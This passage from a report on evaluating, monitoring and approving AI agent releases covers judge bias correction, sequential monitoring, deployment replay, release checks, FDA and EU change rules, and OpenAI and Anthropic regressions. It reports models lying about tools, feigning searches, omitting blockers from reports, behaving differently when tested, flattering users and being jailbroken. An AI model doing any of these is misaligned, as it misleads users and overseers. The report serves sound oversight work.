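This is very close to the 5.6% expected from reweighting when 90% of requests are routine. The apparent excess of failures came from the judge.

The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't add much precision here. The 95% interval is 3.4% to 7.6%, compared with 3.7% to 8.3% for the 400 human grades alone, because the judge's false alarms add noise. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. For these figures λ is about 0.55, the estimate is 5.7% and the interval is 4.0% to 7.4%. Without the judge, people would have to grade about 770 conversations to get the same precision, so the judge saves the shop roughly 370 human grades.

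A worse judge would save less human grading. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The shop's judge is at about 0.5. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades to report results, but the shop needs far more, because 15 conversations would contain about one failure.

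Many researchers skip the correction if their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo found in simulations that this is unsafe. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, tests on uncorrected grades were most likely to report a false difference when agreement was "almost perfect".

People have to grade a random sample of conversations. If staff graded only conversations that led to complaints, the judge's errors on those would poorly predict its errors on others. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not influence which items people grade, though some recent extensions relax this assumption.

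An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of good conversations it passes):

failure rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's figures, this gives 5.4%. The correction is attractive because a team could measure the judge once and reuse the result for every later version of the agent, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why this is risky. The denominator measures the judge's quality, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying one model's correction to both can reverse a comparison, and in Fiedler's biology test it produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

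The invented shop should therefore have people grade a new sample whenever it changes the agent, because a change such as a friendlier prompt might make the judge more likely to accept wrongful refusals. The shop should also not apply a correction from test conversations to live ones, since real customers write differently.

### Checking a live metric every day

Suppose the shop tests each day's graded conversations against the expected failure rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Many teams use overlapping data from the last few days or weeks, which changes the calculation, but false alarms still accumulate. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran an ordinary test on a moving window after each new observation, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

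*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. It is therefore not valid for a team that keeps checking results until something seems wrong. Sequential tests, such as the betting method that Zhou, Xie and Liu used for grading updates, avoid this problem.

In the invented shop, the hypothesis is that the agent fails in at most 6% of conversations. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each failure that people find doubles the stake, and each success multiplies it by 0.88/0.94, or about 0.936. If the true rate is exactly 6%, the average multiplier is

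(0.06 × 2) + (0.94 × 0.936) = 1

so the stake isn't expected to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can look every day for years, and its total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If the failure rate doubles to 12%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 120 graded conversations, or six days at 20 a day.

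The multipliers in this example suit a rise to 12%. If the rate rose only to 8%, the stake would tend to shrink and the alarm might never sound. Li's method adjusts the size of the bet as results arrive instead of fixing it in advance. Some delay is still unavoidable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and the time taken to detect a real change. A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes detection slower.

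The 6% limit also treats the baseline as known. The shop's prediction of 5.6% had an interval reaching 7.7%, so the agent could exceed 6% without having got worse. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare a lower bound on the live error rate with an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerance. They use PPI for the live bound, so a few true answers and many automated ones are enough. Their method is probably the closest match to what the shop needs, though they tested it on different kinds of task.

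Monitoring all requests together can hide a serious regression. If the agent's failure rate on disputed requests doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall rate in November would rise only from 5.6% to 7.6%. When Li introduced a mild decline in one topic, a single monitor for all topics never detected it, no matter how many conversations the more expensive judge graded. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it, but they need stricter thresholds to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. With two types of request, the shop would wait for a stake of 40 before raising an alarm.

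The shop already plans to have its judge regrade old transcripts every week to check whether the judge has changed, and Li tested a sequential version of this check. The judge regularly regraded a fixed set of human-graded items, and if its grades shifted before the main alarm or soon after it, the monitor attributed the alarm to the judge. The monitor identified the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, and in 110 of the 120 runs where Li gave the judge stricter instructions. The method mainly depends on the fixed set revealing a changed judge before the team acts on the main alarm. A shop that checks its live failure rate every day should therefore regrade some of its old transcripts every day too.

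### Replaying past conversations

All these corrections apply to results the shop already has. A developer can also make the offline test more like live use by giving a candidate version the conversations customers had with the current one.

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to the sampled message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. Those counts serve as forecasts. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

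They tested the simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where its score was zero before and after and so gave no direction. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

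OpenAI reports that the simulation's forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. They forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast, and the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess.

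The simulation came closer than the simple guess that nothing would change for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 types of misbehaviour, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. A developer with a good record of the last version's live behaviour therefore already has a strong forecast, and replay is most useful for finding the behaviours whose rates will change substantially.

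Two details limit what the results prove. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the data used to check those forecasts. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so both would omit any kind of misbehaviour that the graders regularly miss.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, some rates still differed from those in live use. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but it is still a good reason not to judge a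 release by a single week of live data.

The environment matters even more for an agent that acts. If the invented shop replayed last month's conversations against today's payments database, the database would show that version 1.1 had already refunded the customer. The candidate would correctly refuse to issue a second refund and would therefore fail the test. The shop has to restore the database to its state at that point in the conversation, and the refund tool must write to a copy.

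OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem with its employees' coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. It used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and a third to pick out the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. At first, the third model picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

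Old or unrepresentative conversations make poorer tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found errors about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks than for other types, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent traffic.

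The poor results of Challenging Prompts also matter when building a suite from live traffic. Conversations that once went wrong are worth keeping as tests, but they don't show how often a new version will fail. The invented shop needs a separate, random sample of live requests to estimate that rate, and can use the same sample to estimate the shares for reweighting.

### Running a candidate beside the live system

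In a shadow run, the candidate and the current version receive each live request at the same time, but only the current version's reply reaches the customer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shadow runs for software that controls a computer network. The live controller ignores the candidate's proposed actions, while a separate model predicts what each would have cost. The run continues until the predicted difference in cost is stable in varied conditions, including equipment failures.

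A shadow run uses today's requests and data, so it can reveal new kinds of request and slow connections that a replay of last month's traffic would miss. It takes longer, because the developer has to wait for the traffic, and it can't be repeated under identical conditions. It also works for only one reply at a time, because once the customer has answered version 1.1, the conversation no longer follows from what the candidate said. Replay has the same limitation, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated further turns.

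Suppose the invented shop runs a candidate in shadow mode alongside version 1.1 for 2,000 requests, and the two propose the same payment in 1,960. As in a paired offline test, only the other 40 can affect the difference between the versions, so staff check just those, which takes an afternoon. They find that the candidate was right in 22, version 1.1 in 14 and neither in 4. The candidate therefore leads by 8 requests in 2,000, or 0.4 percentage points, and the formula for paired tests gives an interval from −0.2 to +1.0. This is far more precise than the comparison on 400 test cases, but it covers only the payments and would not reveal a mistake that both versions make.

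*PEAR* (2026), which describes a shopping company's search system, arranges these methods in order of cost: offline replay, shadow traffic, a quick test on real users and a longer one. A candidate moves to the next stage only if the whole confidence interval for its effect is above zero. The replay and shadow stages use a model's estimate of how well the search results will sell, and only the later stages measure what customers buy. Two candidates that looked better in the shadow stage later raised orders per daily user by 2.7% and 3.3%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many good candidates the earlier stages rejected.

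### Privacy limits on stored conversations

Developers can't always use the conversations that would make the best tests. For its ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. It also automatically removed identifying details before the analysis. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best describe this filtered traffic.

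The invented shop would have the same problem if customers with disputed claims were less willing to let it reuse their conversations. If it knows the share of disputed requests in all its traffic, it can reweight the conversations to match, but this won't correct for differences within a type of request, for example if the angriest customers refuse most often.

Removing personal details can also break a replay, because the agent needs an order number to find the order. The shop has to replace each order number with an invented one and use the same replacement in the conversation and the copied database. If the candidate in a shadow run uses another provider's model, live customer data goes to a company that the customers may not have agreed to share it with.

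If the shop has promised to delete conversations after 90 days, it can't replay last Christmas's traffic to prepare for next Christmas. But it can save the number of requests of each type and the grades they received before deleting the conversations. Those totals are enough for reweighting, and they don't identify anyone as long as the groups are large.

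## Approving a change: release checks, rollback and change plans agreed in advance

Reviewers at the invented shop check a monthly sample of 200 excluded refund requests and find that version 1.1 of the agent paid five of them. This breaches the indicator for wrongful payments, so from that day every refund needs staff approval. In four of the five cases, customers had damaged the item themselves. The shop now has to fix the agent without losing what version 1.1 does well.

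### From a breach to a new baseline

The developers first check for explanations that wouldn't require a repair. They reread the five conversations in case a reviewer made a mistake, and check that the model snapshot, prompt and refund tool are the ones named in the safety case. They also rerun the 400 test cases on version 1.1. The results are nearly the same as before, so the hosted model probably hasn't changed.

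The agent has had this fault all along, but the suite barely tested for it, since only 6 of its 120 excluded requests involve damage by the customer. Version 1.1 failed one of the six, but a single failure didn't look like a pattern. The shop's returns policy allows customers to return "damaged items". Its author meant items that arrived damaged, but the agent sometimes applies the phrase to any damaged item. Now that the developers know the cause, staff need to approve only the refunds for damaged items.

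The candidate, version 1.2, has one new instruction in its prompt, to find out when the damage happened before paying. The developers leave everything else alone so that they can attribute any difference to that instruction. They also write 30 new test cases. In 20 of them the customer caused the damage, and in the other 10 the item arrived broken and a refund is due. They run both versions on all 430 cases and compare the results with criteria they set beforehand:

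| Check (invented example) | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the 400 earlier cases | 368 | 369 | No loss of 3 points or more within the 95% interval |
| Payments on 140 excluded requests | 7 | 0 | At most 2 |
| Payments on 210 refunds due | 186 | 183 | At least 179 |
| EX-061, the duplicate refund | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The general comparison leaves out the 30 new cases, which the developers wrote because version 1.1 had this fault. Of the earlier cases, version 1.2 failed five that version 1.1 had passed and passed six that version 1.1 had failed. The interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +1.9 points. In all five failures, the shop owed a refund, but the agent questioned the customer about a broken item for so long that it never paid. The repair therefore harms some honest customers, and someone has to decide whether to accept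 that.

Before that decision, the developers update the safety case. They search for the tag "prompt", which returns the results of the excluded-request, EX-061 and refund-due trials, and replace these with the new results. They also add an indicator for payments on items damaged by customers. Version 1.2 made no wrongful payment in 26 such test requests, but the true rate could still be as high as 11%. This uncertainty does not block the release, because the main claim concerns all excluded requests together, but it is a good reason to keep staff approval for damaged items a while longer.

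The head of the refunds team, who did not write the new prompt, approves the release. The record lists the approver, the exact version, the results, the five lost cases and the reason for accepting them. If the developers then change even one line of the prompt, they have a new candidate.

Software can enforce part of this step. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams build safety and legal requirements into the process of releasing machine learning systems. One approach is compliance-as-code, in which developers write each requirement as a rule a computer can check. The release software then blocks any update that misses a safety threshold or whose origin nobody can verify, and saves the result in a standard format for auditors. Such rules could check the shop's four criteria, but they couldn't judge whether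 the change justifies treating five customers badly.

Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use. Existing tools rarely connected live signals, development records and the people responsible. The two people who screened the studies often disagreed about which to include. Their agreement score at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 1 is perfect, so another team might have chosen a rather different set of 44 studies.

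The shop then releases version 1.2 gradually. It assigns a random 5% of customers to the new version and leaves the rest on version 1.1, so that both versions handle the same kinds of request over the same days. After 500 conversations without a breach, it raises the share to 25%, and later to 100%. A failure that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 99% chance of appearing in the first 500, but one that occurs in 0.1% has only a 39% chance. The first stage therefore protects the shop mainly against frequent, obvious faults.

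The shop also decides in advance what would make it roll back to the previous version. A single refund above an item's price would be enough. To roll back, the developers need the old prompt, model snapshot and refund tool, and they should have practised the switch. They also have to keep the staff approval rule, because version 1.1 still has its original fault. Rolling back won't recover money the agent has already paid out. If the provider has withdrawn the January model snapshot, the developers can't restore version 1.1, and staff will handle refunds themselves instead.

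Staff lift the approval rule for damaged items once they have checked about 60 requests for items that customers damaged and found no wrongful payments. This puts the upper bound on the failure rate near 5%. If the next monthly sample is also free of breaches, the shop accepts version 1.2 as its new baseline. It stores the results for all 430 cases, the live figures and the approved safety case, and keeps the record of version 1.1.

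### Changes the agent makes by itself

Some adjustments happen too quickly for anyone to approve them. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a user tells an agent that "monthly" should have been "quarterly", and the agent updates its memory so that later answers reflect the correction. Xia and colleagues also allow much larger adjustments during operation, including changes to the structure of prompts and a technique called Transformer², which adjusts a model's weights for each task. A team that lets its agent rewrite its prompt in this way is allowing the agent to make a change that only people may make in the invented shop.

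A reasonable rule is that changes affecting later customers should go through redevelopment, while changes that end with the conversation need not. If the refund agent retries a failed order lookup, the effect is over in seconds, and the shop can test the retry beforehand. If the agent concludes from one conversation that courier photographs are unreliable and applies this to everyone, it has changed the shop's policy, and that change should go through redevelopment even if it is only a sentence in a memory file.

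Adjustments during a conversation and redevelopments need different records. For an adjustment, software can log the time, the trigger, the state before and after, and the rule that allowed it. For a redevelopment, the shop needs to record the reason, the exact difference between the versions, both sets of test results, the revised safety case, the approver, and the version to restore if something goes wrong.

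Small logged adjustments can also be signs of a larger problem. If the agent retried lookups in 2% of test conversations but retries them in 20% of live ones, the order system has probably become less reliable since the tests, and the stored results may no longer describe the agent's performance.

People also need to take over when an agent's own adjustments are not enough. Xia and colleagues describe a medical assistant whose diagnoses repeatedly conflict with guidelines when users write in languages with little training data. Once the automatic evaluator's confidence crosses a set threshold, a human expert reviews the cases and decides on a remedy.

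### How small losses accumulate

Once version 1.2 is the baseline, the shop will compare version 1.3 with it, then version 1.4 with version 1.3, and so on. This is convenient because the latest version is already running and its results are recent. But if ten successive releases each lose 1 percentage point, the agent ends up 10 points worse than it started, although no single comparison showed a loss of more than 1 point.

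A non-inferiority test can let small losses accumulate when each candidate is compared with the version before it. Suppose ten candidates in a row are run on the same 400 cases, and each one fails 10 cases its predecessor passed and passes 6 its predecessor failed. Each time, the pass rate falls by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval for the change of −2.96 to +0.96. That is just within a 3-point margin, so all ten candidates pass the test. An agent that began with 368 passes (92%) now has 328 (82%), and its failures have more than doubled, from 32 to 72.

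The decline is obvious in the same data if the shop compares the tenth release with the original version. If 60 of the original passes now fail and 20 of the original failures now pass, the interval is from −14.3 to −5.7 points. The shop would have noticed the problem by the third or fourth release if it had also applied the 3-point margin to the total loss.

The shop therefore keeps version 1.1 as a fixed reference and compares every candidate with both that version and the latest one. If the first two releases use up 2 of the 3 points allowed, later releases can use only 1 more unless the agent improves. The team can still choose to use up points, for instance by switching to a cheaper model, but it has to do so openly.

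Comparing candidates only with the fixed reference would create the opposite problem. If the agent improves from 92% to 97%, a later candidate could lose all 5 points and still match version 1.1. Comparing candidates with the latest version as well protects recent gains. If the best version so far were used instead of these two references, good candidates would fail against it, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

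Both comparisons measure a candidate against earlier versions, so every candidate must also meet the absolute limits in the safety case. The comparisons are still needed because the share of due refunds that the agent pays could fall from 88% to 81% without going below the 80% minimum.

A fixed reference eventually stops being useful, because the provider withdraws its model or few of the original cases remain in the suite. When the shop chooses a new reference, it should record how much of the loss budget it has already used, because otherwise the change would restore the full budget. Somebody should approve the new reference as carefully as a release.

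### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a release decision of this kind in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. The safety comparison used GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the predecessor for both models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the two new models, reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, a problem covered under the heading "Blocker Deception". This matters because a user who receives a report that looks finished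 has no reason to ask whether a file was missing.

When OpenAI released the models, it added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. This changed the product rather than the model, so another company building an agent on GPT-6.2 would have to write and test its own instructions. The improvement in Codex could be lost if someone later shortens the instructions, so the two tests belong in Codex's regression suite, run with the instructions in place.

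OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the limits of what the models refuse in high-risk areas in response, and comments that this only partly mitigated the regression. At GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had described that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the size of the later regression is unstated, GPT-6.2 could be either more or less robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the same set of attacks on all three models would show which.

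Mowshowitz is not reassured that most alignment scores stayed level, because GPT-6 Astra already seemed poorly aligned and matching it is no great achievement. Mowshowitz also expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so that equal scores mean alignment is getting worse. OpenAI's results lend this second argument some support, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which could keep its scores level while its ordinary behaviour got worse. The results do not show how large this effect was.

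The baseline had changed between the two releases. According to the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected some results on 22 September 2026 because of a misconfiguration, and updated some of the alignment tests. Anyone who had copied the original figures would have compared GPT-6.2 with the wrong numbers, a mistake they could avoid by checking the public change log.

It was also unclear which version people had tried. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that the models declared complete too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. That may be true, but late changes also raise the question of which safety tests OpenAI ran afterwards. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by freezing the candidate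 before testing.

OpenAI also releases its models in stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, researchers first confine a model to sandboxes (isolated computing environments), then test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use before releasing it to the public. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Checking a model this early makes sense because a coding agent with access to the company's own systems could do harm before any customer sees it.

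### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The companies in these examples set their own release rules, but in medicine a regulator may have to approve a change first. A manufacturer that significantly alters an authorised device generally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the altered version. This requirement is poorly suited to software that its developers could usefully retrain every few months.

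A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts.

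The description of planned modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It specifies whether the software will make them automatically or people will make them by hand, and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital its own. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep the list short and include only changes they can test.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop and check each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users, including what the manufacturer will tell them and how it will monitor the result.

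In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications. For each one, it compares the modified device with the unmodified device. It also considers how one modification might affect another and assesses the effect of making them all. The unmodified device serves as a fixed reference, and the assessment directly addresses losses that accumulate over several modifications.

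Section 515C contains a similar safeguard across companies. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, the comparison could use a baseline that already includes small losses from another company's changes.

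A plan covers improvements to a device but not a new use for it. The FDA illustrated this in a 2019 discussion paper with hypothetical software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Retraining the software to give fewer false alarms, without missing more real emergencies, would fit a plan written for that purpose. If the developer then found that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wanted to advertise this, the software would need another review. By the same logic, a plan for the invented refund agent could cover new prompts and model snapshots, but not an increase in its refund limit from $100 to $500.

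In February 2020, before section 515C existed, the FDA authorised one of the first devices with such a plan, Caption Guidance. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and estimating whether the image is good enough for a diagnosis. In the study that supported the authorisation, nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients.

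The regulation the FDA created for this type of device requires a change protocol. The manufacturer must state how large a change to the technical specifications or the approved use could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes within the protocol, the manufacturer must specify the measurements, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis. A developer could use almost the same wording to define a non-inferiority margin.

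The manufacturer has to follow the authorised plan and document each change and its test results in its quality system, where FDA inspectors can examine them. If a retrained model fails its tests, the manufacturer can't relax the criteria and release it under the same plan. The manufacturer proposes the measurements, margins and sample sizes, but the FDA has to accept them. The three-part structure comes from non-binding guidance, so a manufacturer may propose a different one.

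### Monitoring and planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a related idea to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of regulated products such as machinery. The invented refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

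Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The provider keeps the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, in the technical documentation. These reports and a description of the system and its risks together form a fairly complete baseline, though the Act does not use that word or require a safety case.

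Under Article 72, the provider must also run a post-market monitoring system that follows a written plan. The provider must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from the organisations that use it, and check that the AI system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious cases.

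Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements, or a change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 explicitly exempts planned changes. The provider must determine the changes to the system and its performance at the time of the initial assessment, and describe them in the technical documentation along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

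It is less clear how this applies to a system that does not learn by itself but whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months. The explicit exception in Article 43 covers only systems that continue to learn, but the general definition seems to exempt any change the provider had planned that leaves the intended purpose the same. A provider that relied on "we will move to newer models" as its plan would have a weak basis for skipping an assessment, because that sentence doesn't specify how the new model will perform or how the provider will check it. A plan that names the test suite, the margin and the absolute limits would be much easier to defend.

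The AI Act differs most from the American system in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews a change plan before it authorises the device. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas assess their own conformity, so perhaps no outsider will read the description of planned changes until an authority asks for it. Outside assessors examine some systems, including certain biometric systems and many medical devices.

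The Act leaves most of the engineering to the provider. It sets no general figure for acceptable accuracy or for how much accuracy may drop between versions, and it does not require a gradual rollout or a comparison with a fixed reference version. But a provider that discovers its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

The retention periods also suit auditors better than developers. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but may delete the automatic logs under their control after six months unless other law requires longer. A provider that keeps only the minimum could prove years later what score a version received, but could not regrade its old live conversations with a better grader or replay them with a new candidate version. To do either, it must plan from the start to store them longer, within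 the limits of data protection law.

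## Two releases whose faults the tests missed

OpenAI and Anthropic test new versions extensively before release, but both have released versions that users found worse than the old ones. In two cases, from April 2025 and the spring of 2026, the company later published what its tests had shown, so outsiders can work out where the checks failed.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

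OpenAI makes an update like this by training an existing model further. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

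The combined model generally did well in offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, and the few users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model at length, thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

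None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed this risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

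OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the testers. The criticism is fair, but easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about most of those updates, blocking every update that worried them would have stopped most of the good ones.

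The A/B result also deserved less weight because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the A/B test counted too. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. If the invented shop trained its refund agent on customers' ratings and then asked customers to rate it, an agent that paid out on excluded requests would probably get excellent scores.

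OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release alone would not have helped much, because the A/B test had already given the update to a small group of users and its measurements had not revealed the fault.

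OpenAI explained the sycophancy twice within a week. In the first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and did not mention the testers' doubts or the missing test. It promised changes to training and prompts, more testing by users before release, and broader evaluations. In the fuller account of 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give testers' judgement more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates together with their known limitations.

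### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around its models. Companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In use (2026) | Days | Results before release |
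|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a fault | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | No fault found |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No regression found |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests detected a small loss, which Anthropic judged acceptable in return for the speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the tests caught none of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one. Anthropic added notices reminding users that they could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on medium. This was poor evidence that they were content, because people tend to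 leave default settings alone. Anthropic restored the old default after more users objected.

The caching fault was a programming error. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, and discard it after a period of inactivity. If a user returns after that, the servers must reprocess the whole conversation, which is slow and uses up part of the user's allowance. Anthropic meant to reduce this reprocessing by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

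This change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested builds meant for customers. In effect, Anthropic had tested a different configuration from the one many customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

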